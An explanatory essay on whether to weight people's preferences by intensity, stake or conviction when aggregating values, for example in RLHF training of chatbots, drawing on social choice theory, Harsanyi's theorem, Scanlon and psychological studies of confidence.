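# Weighting preferences by strength of conviction when aggregating values for AI

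## What does it mean to weight a preference by its strength?

Weighting preferences by strength means giving a person who badly wants an outcome more influence over a group's decision than a person who barely minds. The alternative is to count only how many people favour each option. Political theorists have argued about the idea since at least the 1950s, and economists have designed voting systems around it. Companies that train AI systems now face a version of this choice, because they have to decide how a chatbot behaves when its millions of users disagree.

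Suppose a hundred people share one chatbot, and many of them ask it how to lose weight quickly before a wedding. Answer A gives a diet plan, and answer B gives the same plan with a warning about eating disorders. Sixty people slightly prefer A, with a strength of 1. The other forty prefer B, and the choice matters three times as much to them, so their preference has a strength of 3. A wins by 60 to 40 under majority rule, but B wins by 120 to 60 when the strengths are added up.

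Using the figures 1 and 3 assumes that someone can find out how much each person cares, on a scale that means the same thing for everybody. The example includes no argument for this assumption, and many people would not accept it.

### Intensity, conviction and stake

"Feeling strongly" can mean several things. *Intensity* is how much more a person wants one outcome than another. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate it with two couples choosing between bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio, and conversation for the evening. Three of the four people have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and has already listened to chamber music all afternoon. He wants to sit and chat and would go along with anything else only grudgingly, so his preference is intense. But he has no principled objection to bridge, and a dull game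 would hardly affect his life.

*Conviction* is a strongly held view about what is right, and it can conflict with what a person wants. Kendall and Carey, drawing on the philosopher F. H. Bradley, describe a man with a month's pay who wants more than anything to disappear and start again, but goes home to his family out of duty. In the chatbot case, a retired nurse who would never ask about crash diets and finds warnings tedious to read might still think it wrong to leave the warning out. Her view concerns what other people receive, which Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls a "nosy" preference.

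The difference between wanting and judging matters because a judgement can be mistaken in a way that a want cannot. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) accepts that intensity should ideally influence decisions about wants but questions its relevance to judgements. The nurse's certainty is some evidence of how upset she will be if she loses, but much weaker evidence that she is right about warnings.

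A *stake* is how much a decision affects a person's life, regardless of how they feel about it. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey 2010) treats stakes as effects on a person's interests, in the sense of human flourishing and not just money, and states that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power over it. A nineteen-year-old with the first signs of an eating disorder might slightly prefer A because it is shorter, and have no opinion about what chatbots ought to do. Yet the choice may affect her life more than that of anyone else in the hundred. Weighting by intensity would count her preference as one point for A. Weighting by stake would give her many points, but it is not obvious that they should go to A.

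In the 60/40 example, "strength" means intensity.

### Reports, rules and how to score them

Nobody observes the strength of a preference directly, so a decision-maker has to rely on reports. An *ordinal* report says which option a person prefers ("B over A"), and a *cardinal* report also says by how much ("B over A, by 3"). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) lists several formats AI developers could use, including approval votes, comparisons of two answers, full or partial rankings, and ratings as loose as "between 7 and 9". Comparisons and rankings are ordinal, no matter how many options are ranked.

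An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's reports into one decision or one model behaviour. Majority rule and adding up strengths are both aggregation rules. The choice between rules can settle the outcome even when all the reports are ordinal, as Conitzer and colleagues show with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
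| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. The results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the method discards the narrowest one, A's one-vote win over B, and B wins.

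Adding up strengths can look like a different kind of thing from voting, but it amounts to a majority vote in which each person casts as many votes as their strength. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version of this for stakes. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests, and let $f$ be a concave function, which makes a given gain count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. In a vote between $x$ and $y$, give person $i$ the weight

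$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|.$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted majority always favours the option with the larger sum of $f(I_i)$, because the total weight behind $x$ minus the total weight behind $y$ equals the difference between the two sums. When $f$ leaves the numbers unchanged, this is plain addition, and replacing interests with intensities gives 60 × 1 against 40 × 3. The weights apply to a particular pair of options, so a person who counts for 3 in one contest may count for almost nothing in the next. The result also depends on people voting in line with their interests, which the nineteen-year-old does not do.

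The *welfare optimum* is the option with the highest sum of everyone's true intensities. If each person puts a value of 0 on the answer they like less, A is worth 60 and B is worth 120, so B is the welfare optimum. Some authors use the average instead of the sum (0.6 against 1.2), which gives the same winner when the set of people is fixed. Only true intensities count, so if the forty only pretended to care three times as much and their true intensity is also 1, the optimum is A.

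*Distortion* measures how badly a rule can miss that optimum. It is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the option the rule picks, in the worst case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, make "worst case" precise. Adapted to a rule that picks a single answer $y$ after seeing reports $P$, their definition reads

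$$\mathrm{Dist}(y; P) = \sup_{r \text{ consistent with } P} \; \frac{\max_{y'} W_r(y')}{W_r(y)},$$

where $r$ stands for a possible set of true values and $W_r$ for the welfare that follows from them. The search runs over every set of values that could have produced the reports. In the example majority rule picks A and the ratio is 120/60, or 2. But majority rule sees only the 60/40 split, and the same split is consistent with forty people whose strength is 30 (a ratio of 20) or 300 (a ratio of 200). Nothing in the ballots puts a ceiling on it. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, state the general point: without further assumptions, unbounded distortion is inevitable. Their way out is to assume that something is known about voters' stakes and to reweight the voters accordingly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same ratio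 to language models, dividing the best average utility that any way of responding could give users by the average utility that the trained model gives them.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority rule between two options is strategyproof because a supporter of A who votes for B only helps B. Adding up reported strengths is far from strategyproof. If one of A's sixty supporters reports a strength of 62 instead of 1, A wins by 121 to 120.

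The natural defence is *normalisation*, rescaling each person's reports so that no one gains influence merely by using bigger numbers. With a single choice between two options, this also removes all information about intensity. If everyone's favourite scores 1 and the other option scores 0, the totals are 60 and 40 again, as under majority rule. Normalised reports can reflect intensity only when they cover several options or issues, so that caring more about one means caring relatively less about another.

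### Dahl's problem and Kendall and Carey's reply

Some assemblies took intensity into account long before anyone had a theory of it. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, give the example of Sparta, where citizens voted by shouting. Judges shut in a nearby house, who could hear the assembly but not see it, decided which shout was louder. A determined minority could win if it was not too small.

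The classic modern statement is in the political scientist Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In a passage quoted by Kendall and Carey, Dahl says that a person who finds majority rule reasonable when both sides care about equally might find it "intolerable" when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. The 60/40 example adds numbers to this case. Dahl also says that probably no one would advocate majority rule for every situation.

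Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes that comes with a warning about its accuracy, quotes Dahl as writing that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". According to the notes, he concluded that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solves it. On this account, minorities are safe mainly because most citizens already agree on basic values, which rules out the worst options. Democratic decision-making breaks down when two equal groups hold strong and opposed views, as before the American Civil War.

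Kendall and Carey accepted that there was a problem but criticized how others had handled it. They observed that Dahl appealed to stability to justify dropping majority rule in the hard cases and gave no ethical reason for doing so. The theorist Henry Mayo had conceded in 1960 that, in such artificial terms, letting a lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. Kendall and Carey wrote that his only justification for his stance was that the situation would not arise, except possibly with "alienated or permanent" minorities. They also doubted that opinion polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way that is useful to a political system, and they rejected the view that intense preferences should win "just because they are intense". Their own concern was that a system undermines its aims when it fails to draw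 out the cooperation available to it. That gives even someone who thinks Mr. Smith has no special claim to get his way a reason to pay attention to his mood.

Economists later restated the problem in terms of money. Posner and Weyl imagine a park that 10,000 people value at $100 each and that 11,000 people would pay $2 each to avoid. The majority blocks it, although building it would produce a net gain of $978,000. They use the example to support quadratic voting, in which people buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. This suggests that they reject Dahl's pessimism about procedures.

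### Why the problem arises for AI

People who disagree about how to spend an evening can split up, but users of one AI model all get answers from the same trained system. Letting each user adjust the model resolves some disagreements. The forty, for example, could switch warnings on. But this doesn't help the nurse, who already knows about eating disorders and cares about what the chatbot tells strangers. Nosy preferences like this are common in disputes over AI behaviour, and individual settings can't satisfy them.

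Much of a model's behaviour comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model on people's comparisons of its answers. Conitzer and colleagues describe RLHF in three steps.

1. **Comparisons.** The developer shows a *labeler*, a person whose comparisons or ratings help to train the model, a prompt and two answers, and asks which is better. Some variants ask for rankings or scores.
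2. **Reward model.** The developer fits a second model, usually a neural network, that assigns each answer a single number, its reward. The fit is good when the rewards predict the labelers' choices.
3. **Training.** The developer trains the original model to produce answers with high rewards, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

The link between rewards and choices in the second step is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*. In words, the chance that a labeler chooses one answer over another rises with its lead in value. In symbols, for answers $y$ and $y'$ with rewards $r(y)$ and $r(y')$,

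$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

The chance that one option is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A lead of 0 gives a 50% chance, a lead of 1 about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

If the hundred people go through this process as labelers and each picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model matches that figure by giving A a lead of about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40). As Halpern and colleagues explain, the usual reading of such a number treats labelers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. On that reading, a lead of 0.41 means only that A is a slightly better answer. The forty people who care a great deal about B count as a modest amount of noise, and the result would be the same if they hardly cared.

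The third step can then enlarge the majority's advantage. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that labelers prefer A to B by three to two and that the original model gave both answers equally often. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 98% of the time with $\beta = 10$.

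A developer could have pooled the same people's views differently. One common practice, according to Halpern and colleagues, is to take a majority vote among the labelers on each pair before fitting a model. The data then record only that A beat B, so a 60/40 split looks the same as 99 to 1. The developer could instead ask for ratings and average them. B would then win if people reported honestly, but a single labeler could overturn the result by giving a large enough number. Writing down principles for the model to follow, as in constitutional AI, still requires someone to decide whose principles to include and which of them gives way in a conflict. Each of these procedures determines how much the forty's extra strength counts, if it counts at all, even when the developer has never thought about intensity.

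## Should stronger convictions count for more?

The main argument for counting strength is about welfare. If a decision is good to the extent that it makes people better off, a rule that ignores how much each person gains or loses will sometimes pick the worse option. Majority rule does this in the case of the hundred chatbot users, if the strengths of 1 and 3 are right. That conclusion depends on adding people's gains and losses together, which needs its own argument.

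### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The classical utilitarians barely offered a justification for summing effects across individuals, according to Greaves in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects on each individual but never explained why they should add these effects rather than combine them another way. The economist John Harsanyi tried to provide a justification with a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

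The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of answer A and a 70% chance of answer B. In the form that Greaves gives, the premises are:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for the group, obeys expected utility theory. Roughly, one can attach a number to each outcome so that a better lottery always has a higher average, weighting each number by its probability.
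2. Each person's own ranking obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall. (This is a *Pareto* principle.)

It follows that the overall value of a lottery $p$ is a weighted sum of its values for individuals,

$$W(p) = \sum_i a_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x),$$

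where $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility from outcome $x$ and each weight $a_i$ is positive. Mongin (1994) states a version that needs only part of the third premise, namely that the group is indifferent whenever everyone is. The weights can then be negative, and Harsanyi noted that ruling this out takes a further postulate.

If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, they must be equally good overall, so a lottery's overall value depends only on how good it is for each person. Its value, both for each person and for the group, is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An even mixture of two lotteries is therefore halfway between them on every one of these values. This is only possible if overall value is a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant.

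An example from Posner and Weyl shows why majority rule conflicts with the premises. They imagine a series of public projects, each of which gives two people 100 and costs a third person 300. A majority approves every one. Suppose a fair draw decides who loses. Before the draw, each person expects to lose about 33 on average, so all three would prefer no project, and by premise 3 having no project is better. But majority rule ranks each of the three possible projects above doing nothing, so premise 1 requires the draw to rank above doing nothing too. Taking turns at losing doesn't help either, because, as Posner and Weyl point out, a community that keeps approving such projects gradually impoverishes everybody.

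The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 1 in 1967 on grounds of fairness. If two patients need one kidney equally, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to the first, even though the two outcomes are equally good. Under expected utility theory, the coin toss can't be better. Diamond's objection is a serious one to plain addition, but it doesn't support majority rule, since someone who cares about a fair chance for each patient has no obvious reason to ignore how much each stands to lose.

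The more important limitation for weighting preferences is that the theorem doesn't determine the weights $a_i$. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change how that person ranks any lotteries, so the premises don't fix one person's scale relative to another's. With equal weights, B wins, but if each of the forty gets a weight of one third, A wins by 60 to 40, and both sums satisfy every premise. Harsanyi acknowledged that his postulates allowed other considerations to influence the weights, and that further postulates could exclude this only to the extent that comparisons between people have an objective basis.

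Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. A rational person choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member and taking on that member's tastes, would maximise the average of everyone's utility. According to *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi therefore thought it irrational to weight people unevenly. But averaging requires everyone's utilities to be on a common scale, so the thought experiment relies on comparisons between people and can't replace them.

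There is also a dispute about what the theorem's utilities measure. A utility function of this kind summarises choices under risk. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that it need not measure well-being, in which case the sum of these utilities isn't the total well-being that utilitarians wanted. If one user likes B moderately but hates gambling, and another likes B a great deal but is relaxed about risk, their utilities may not reflect the difference in how much B benefits them. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) starts from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and shows that anyone who obeys the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum. This result connects the theorem more firmly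 to utilitarianism, though the sum is still weighted.

### Minorities who lose on what matters most to them

Posner and Weyl make the welfare argument with Proposition 8, the ban on same-sex marriage that Californians approved in 2008 by 52% to 48%. They think it almost certainly burdened gay and lesbian people more than it benefited the majority, many of whom saw a moral or religious position vindicated but hardly any change in their own lives.

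Their calculation assumes that a same-sex couple would pay $100,000 for the right to marry and that a single LGBT voter would pay $20,000 for the option. With LGBT people at 4% of a population of 38 million, they put the total at $57 billion. They then cancel out heterosexual opponents of the ban against an equal number of supporters, which leaves 3.04 million supporters. For the ban to have increased welfare, each of these would have had to value it at $18,750, almost a third of the median household income. They find $6,000 more realistic.

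The estimate is very rough. For example, Posner and Weyl take 0.7% of the state's people as the number of same-sex couples, although 0.7% was the share of households. This mistake doesn't reverse the result. Without the couples' $26.6 billion, the total is still $30.4 billion, or $10,000 per extra supporter, which is more than the $6,000 they guess each would pay. The $6,000 guess matters more, and they give no measurement to support it. If the extra supporters had cared enough to pay $20,000 each, the same method would have endorsed the ban.

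Posner and Weyl expect this to be rare because people usually care more about their everyday lives than about moral or ideological questions. This seems plausible for the average voter but less so for committed activists, and it leaves a minority's protection dependent on how strongly other people disapprove of them. One objection is that either there is a right to same-sex marriage or there isn't, whatever anyone would pay. Posner and Weyl answer that courts and legislatures recognise rights only when those rights have enough political support, so a minority does better under a system that takes into account how much its members care. That is a reasonable answer about which institutions would protect people in practice, but it doesn't show that the strength of the majority's disapproval *should* have counted at all. Posner and Weyl also accept that their system would have been useless against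 the Jim Crow laws in the American South, where Black citizens could not vote.

Another worry is that the argument treats current preferences as fixed. Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) questions whether formal efficiency is a broad enough standard for judging a political process, because politics has purposes beyond serving current preferences. People also change their minds through politics, and a decision that reflects how strongly everyone feels now may be worse than one reached after more argument. If this is right, the welfare case is strongest for preferences that people would still hold after discussion. Harsanyi similarly allowed readers to replace actual preferences with "true" ones, meaning those that people would have with perfect information, logic and care.

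### Does equality require equal weight?

Many people would object that people are equals and should have an equal say. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely regard equal weight for each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy, and quotes Dahl on the "intrinsically equal worth" of all human beings. On this view the forty have no complaint, since each of them had one vote like everyone else.

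A utilitarian can reply that adding up strengths also treats people equally, because a benefit of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. A voting system can also register strength while giving everyone the same voting power. In *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) propose giving each voter one regular vote on each of several proposals, plus one bonus vote to cast on any of them. A minority can then win the issue it cares about most. So equality of persons isn't enough to show that strength should never count. It is a better argument against giving someone more influence over every issue because they report bigger numbers on all of them.

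Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal power is itself disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because it puts people with a lot to lose under the control of people whom the decision barely affects. A country that decided every village's local affairs by national vote would show its citizens little respect, even though they all had an equal vote. They also argue from autonomy that if people should decide for themselves on matters that concern only them, those with more at stake in a shared decision should have more power over it. Their principle gives everyone one vote when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is reasonable to assume in national elections.

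Weighting by stakes differs from John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey call unacceptable. They say expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, though experts may still persuade voters in the debate before a vote.

One practical advantage is that an official who knows how much each person has at stake can set the weights before anyone votes. The vote is still necessary because the size of a person's stake doesn't show which option they favour. With the weights fixed, voting sincerely between two options remains the best strategy, as it is under ordinary majority rule. This advantage disappears if the official has to ask people what their stakes are.

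Under this principle, people with no stake get no formal power, so among the hundred users, the retired nurse who would never ask about crash diets may have no say in the decision. Whether she does depends on what counts as an interest, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey say only a general theory of justice can settle. People who disagree about justice will therefore disagree about the weights.

The nineteen-year-old with early signs of an eating disorder presents the opposite difficulty. Suppose her stake is 70, everyone else's equals the strength used earlier, and she votes for A. A now wins by 129 to 120, so her large weight has helped to defeat the answer that would protect her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest informed deliberation to correct mistakes about consequences, and trustees for people who can't represent themselves. But they would treat all adults above a threshold of competence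 alike, and she is presumably above it. Someone who wants the decision to reflect her stake may have to estimate her interests directly instead of giving her more votes.

People who accept weighting by stakes still disagree about the formula. Angell and Huseby, who base such weighting on personal autonomy, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections and defend an alternative, the Independent Proportionality Criterion.

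### The man who wants to build a monument

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives perhaps the clearest reason for weighting preferences by what is at stake rather than by how strongly people feel. In Scanlon (1975), *Preference and urgency*, he considers a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about eating well, but Scanlon denies that this makes his claim to other people's help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

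If strength is measured by what a person would sacrifice, a rule that adds strengths has to treat the two claims alike, or even put the monument first. Scanlon calls standards that rely only on the preferences of those affected *subjective*, and all others *objective*. He argues that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions about which claims are morally urgent, and that in practice we seem to use objective ones.

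Harsanyi's appeal to "true" preferences doesn't resolve the case, because the man may know all the facts, reason carefully and still prefer the monument. A utilitarian could reply that if the monument would improve his life more than food would, helping to build it does more good. This reply has some force, since people who give him food against his wishes may be replacing his view of a good life with their own. But Scanlon's point concerns what the man can demand from others. He can skip meals to pay for the monument himself, but it doesn't follow that his neighbours owe him help with it.

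Scanlon found the available reasons for favoring objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular. Food seems urgent partly because most people agree that it is, and a member of the man's sect might list different needs as urgent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey face the same difficulty, because they note that many theories of justice let people's interests depend substantially on their own view of what is important. On such a theory the monument counts for something, but the argument against weighting by intensity alone requires only that it could count for less than the man's willingness to starve would suggest.

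### When a conviction is a belief

The man at least wants the religious monument, whereas the nurse wants nothing for herself from the warning about eating disorders. In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*, the political theorist Peter Jones examined how well decision processes separate intense wants from strong beliefs. He looked at pressure groups, vote trading and point voting, which all respond to intensity, and asked whether they can be criticized for mixing the two. Ratings of chatbot answers don't separate them either. A labeler who gives B a 9 and A a 2 may want the warning for her own use or may think it is wrong to leave it out, and she would give the same ratings in either case.

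One problem with treating the nurse's conviction as a want and adding it to the total is that satisfying it may not benefit her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, after he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. The cure doesn't plausibly make Parfit's own life go better. It is also unclear whether the nurse benefits when a stranger reads a warning and she never hears about it. One possible solution is to count a desire towards a person's welfare only so far as she has it for her own sake.

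Adding the nurse's conviction can also count the same interests twice. If she supports B because it helps vulnerable users, the sum already includes the benefit to those users, and giving her three more points counts it again.

The best argument for giving stronger convictions more weight is that overriding them can do real harm. Forcing a pacifist to fight, for example, injures him in a way that outvoting him on a tax rate does not. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise an "agency" interest in conducting one's own life, which seems to cover convictions about one's own conduct. Such convictions then count because of what the decision does to the person who holds them. A Muslim user who asks a chatbot for recipes without pork has this kind of claim, but a user who wants it to refuse pork recipes to everybody has a much weaker one, even if he feels just as strongly.

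That leaves the conviction as a judgement that might be true or false. Here there is a standard result about how much weight a judge should get. Suppose that two options are equally likely to be right, mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and each judge $i$ independently picks the right one with probability $p_i$. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

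$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A judge who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of about 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, enough to outweigh five of the 60% judges but not six. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. The formula doesn't include how sure the judges feel, so a judge's confidence is useful only as evidence about $p_i$, the probability that the judge is right. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept unequal power for better-informed people when everyone shares the same interests, but say that once interests diverge, the extra influence should come through persuasion.

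Harsanyi's theorem covers *risk*, where the probabilities are given, so it doesn't justify adding up beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it doesn't extend to *uncertainty*, where people may hold different probabilities. Suppose two duellists each prefer fighting to making peace because each is nearly certain of winning. Premise 3 seems to imply that the duel is better overall, but at least one of them is badly mistaken. Greaves reports a related argument that people have authority over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

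### Are confident people more often right?

Psychologists have tested whether groups do better by listening to their more confident members. In the best-known experiment, from *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen et al., 2010), pairs of people watched two brief displays of striped patches, and each person said privately which display contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. When their answers differed, the two talked it over and gave a joint answer.

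Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better than their better member. The results fitted a model in which people share how confident they are and go with the greater confidence. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how sensitive each person is to small differences in contrast, the model predicts a sensitivity for the pair of

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

With sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair scores 1.27 and beats both members. With 1 and 0.2, it scores 0.85, which is worse than the better member alone. The pair matches its better member when the weaker one is about 41% as sensitive. Bahrami and colleagues found the predicted losses when they made the task harder for one member by adding visual noise. The weaker member's confidence carries too much weight in these pairs because it is on the same scale as the stronger member's but is weaker evidence of the right answer.

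Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the same benefit without any conversation. He paired people who had worked alone and, on each trial, took the answer of whichever person was more confident. This usually beat the better individual, but it did worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence tracks how widely other people share an answer, and tracks accuracy only when the common answer is correct. Bang and colleagues (2014), in *Does Interaction Matter?*, found that when the two people differed greatly in ability, following the more confident answer was far worse than letting them talk.

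In a larger comparison, weighting votes by confidence beat majority voting, but another method beat both. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, tested a method that picks the answer that is more popular than people predict. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they feel no less sure than those who know that the capital is Harrisburg. On the 290 questions for which people had stated their confidence, the new method made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. These figures imply that weighting by confidence led to about 15% fewer errors than majority voting.

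None of these experiments selected people for the strength of their political views. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, did study radical political views, in samples of 381 and 417 people. Participants made simple visual judgements and rated their confidence, and separately filled in questionnaires about politics. The confidence of people with more radical views was a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they revised it less after seeing further evidence. Differences in skill at the task did not explain these results, and the second sample replicated the first. In a related study of two samples (370 and 364 people), *Dogmatism Manifests in Lowered Information Search under Uncertainty*, Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) found that more dogmatic people were less likely to ask for extra information before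 settling on an answer.

In *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked a representative sample of US adults how strongly they opposed these foods and how well they thought they understood them, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. More extreme opponents scored lower on the test but rated their own understanding higher. Samples in the United States, France and Germany gave similar results, as did a study of gene therapy, but attitudes to climate change did not follow the pattern. *Knowledge Overconfidence Is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) later reported the same pattern across seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and for attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines.

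The last two studies show that self-rated understanding would be a bad basis for weights on these subjects, because it would favour some of the people who know least. They are limited evidence about strong conviction in general, because they measure strength of feeling in only one direction, against a scientific consensus. The people least opposed to genetically modified food knew the most, and some of them presumably held their view very strongly.

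All these results depend on questions whose answers an experimenter can check, such as which display contained the odd patch or whether Philadelphia is a state capital. Part of the nurse's conviction can be checked too. She may believe that a short warning leads some readers to seek help, and a trial could show whether it does. But suppose the trial finds that the warning helps one reader in a thousand and mildly annoys the rest. Whether that benefit justifies the annoyance is a question of value, and an experimenter can't mark answers to it right or wrong. Even if there are moral facts, nobody has an agreed list of them against which to test the nurse's track record.

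For the same reason, the finding about radicals and visual judgements doesn't show that radical values are mistaken, and abolitionists were once radicals. It shows only that strong political views and good judgement about one's own reliability don't consistently go together, even on a task where neither side has a motive to get it wrong. This removes one possible argument for giving moral convictions extra weight, which is that people who are very sure have probably noticed something others missed, but it isn't a reason to give those people's convictions less weight than anyone else's.

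### Which kinds of strength have a claim?

The case for giving strong preferences extra weight is best when they concern a person's own life, but it holds only if total welfare is what matters and strength can be compared between people. Weighting by stakes, or how much a person's interests are affected, doesn't depend on feelings and handles Scanlon's monument example better, but it requires defending a view of what people's interests are. A conviction about one's own conduct can get extra weight on either basis. A conviction about how other people should live shouldn't get extra weight just because its holder is certain. If it concerns a fact, the holder's reliability matters, and if it concerns a value, equality suggests counting it once at most.

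These distinctions can decide the outcome for the hundred users. Suppose that $x$ of the forty want the warning for their own use, and that the others think strangers should see it. If every preference counts at its full strength of 3, B wins by 120 to 60 whatever $x$ is. If each conviction about strangers counts only once, B's total is $3x + (40 - x)$, and B wins if $x$ is more than 10. If those convictions don't count at all, B wins only if $x$ is more than 20. A developer who has collected forty ratings with a strength of 3 doesn't know $x$, and would have to ask people *why* they prefer B before choosing between these totals.

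## Can strength of feeling be measured and compared between people?

To add up the preferences of the hundred users, a developer has to measure how strongly each person prefers one answer to the other, and then establish that a score of 3 from one user represents as strong a preference as a 3 from another. Survey researchers and psychologists have several workable ways to measure strength of preference, all with known faults. Comparing strength between people is harder, because data about their choices aren't enough to show whether two people's preferences are equally strong.

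### Asking people how much they care

The easiest way to measure strength of feeling is to ask people about it. A typical survey asks whether they favour or oppose a policy, and then whether they do so a great deal, moderately or a little. Their answers are combined into a score between −3 and 3.

People use rating scales differently. One labeler might give a 9 to every answer she likes and a 2 to every answer she doesn't, while another rates all of his between 5 and 7. Her gap of 7 points and his gap of 2 may reflect equally strong preferences.

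*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) describes further problems. Respondents face no consequences for exaggerating or reporting an opinion they don't have. Because the questions come one at a time, they can also call every issue very important without giving anything up. In the United States, party loyalty makes this worse. A Democrat who rarely thinks about abortion may choose the strongest answer because that is the party's position, and so get the same score as someone who would cross the country to protest.

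Researchers often add a question about how important the issue is to the respondent personally. This measures how much someone cares about the subject, but the developer needs to know how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could rate the subject as extremely important and still think that A and B are about equally good.

Cavaillé and her co-authors tested these questions against behaviour. They asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policies, randomly assigning people to different question formats, and then gave them chances to act, such as donating to a gun control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The ordinary scale was reasonably good at identifying the people who acted on their opinions. Adding the importance question helped somewhat, and giving people a limited budget of votes brought the most consistent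 improvement. Ratings therefore contain information about strength of feeling, though willingness to spend money or effort is an imperfect measure of it.

### Money, effort and choices

Economists often measure strength by what a person would pay, and researchers have now tried this with chatbot answers. The main confound is wealth. Suppose that B is better than A by the same amount of well-being, $g$, for two users, and that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth $W$. The most each would pay for B is the $m$ that solves

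$$\ln W - \ln(W - m) = g, \quad \text{so} \quad m = W(1 - e^{-g}).$$

With $g = 0.01$, a user with \$20,000 would pay about \$199 and a user with \$500,000 would pay about \$4,975. If we add up the payments, the richer user counts 25 times as much for the same benefit.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, note that the economist Paul Samuelson called adding up money measures of this kind a "perversion". They also construct an example in which two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but adding money values ranks them in the opposite order from adding comparable utilities.

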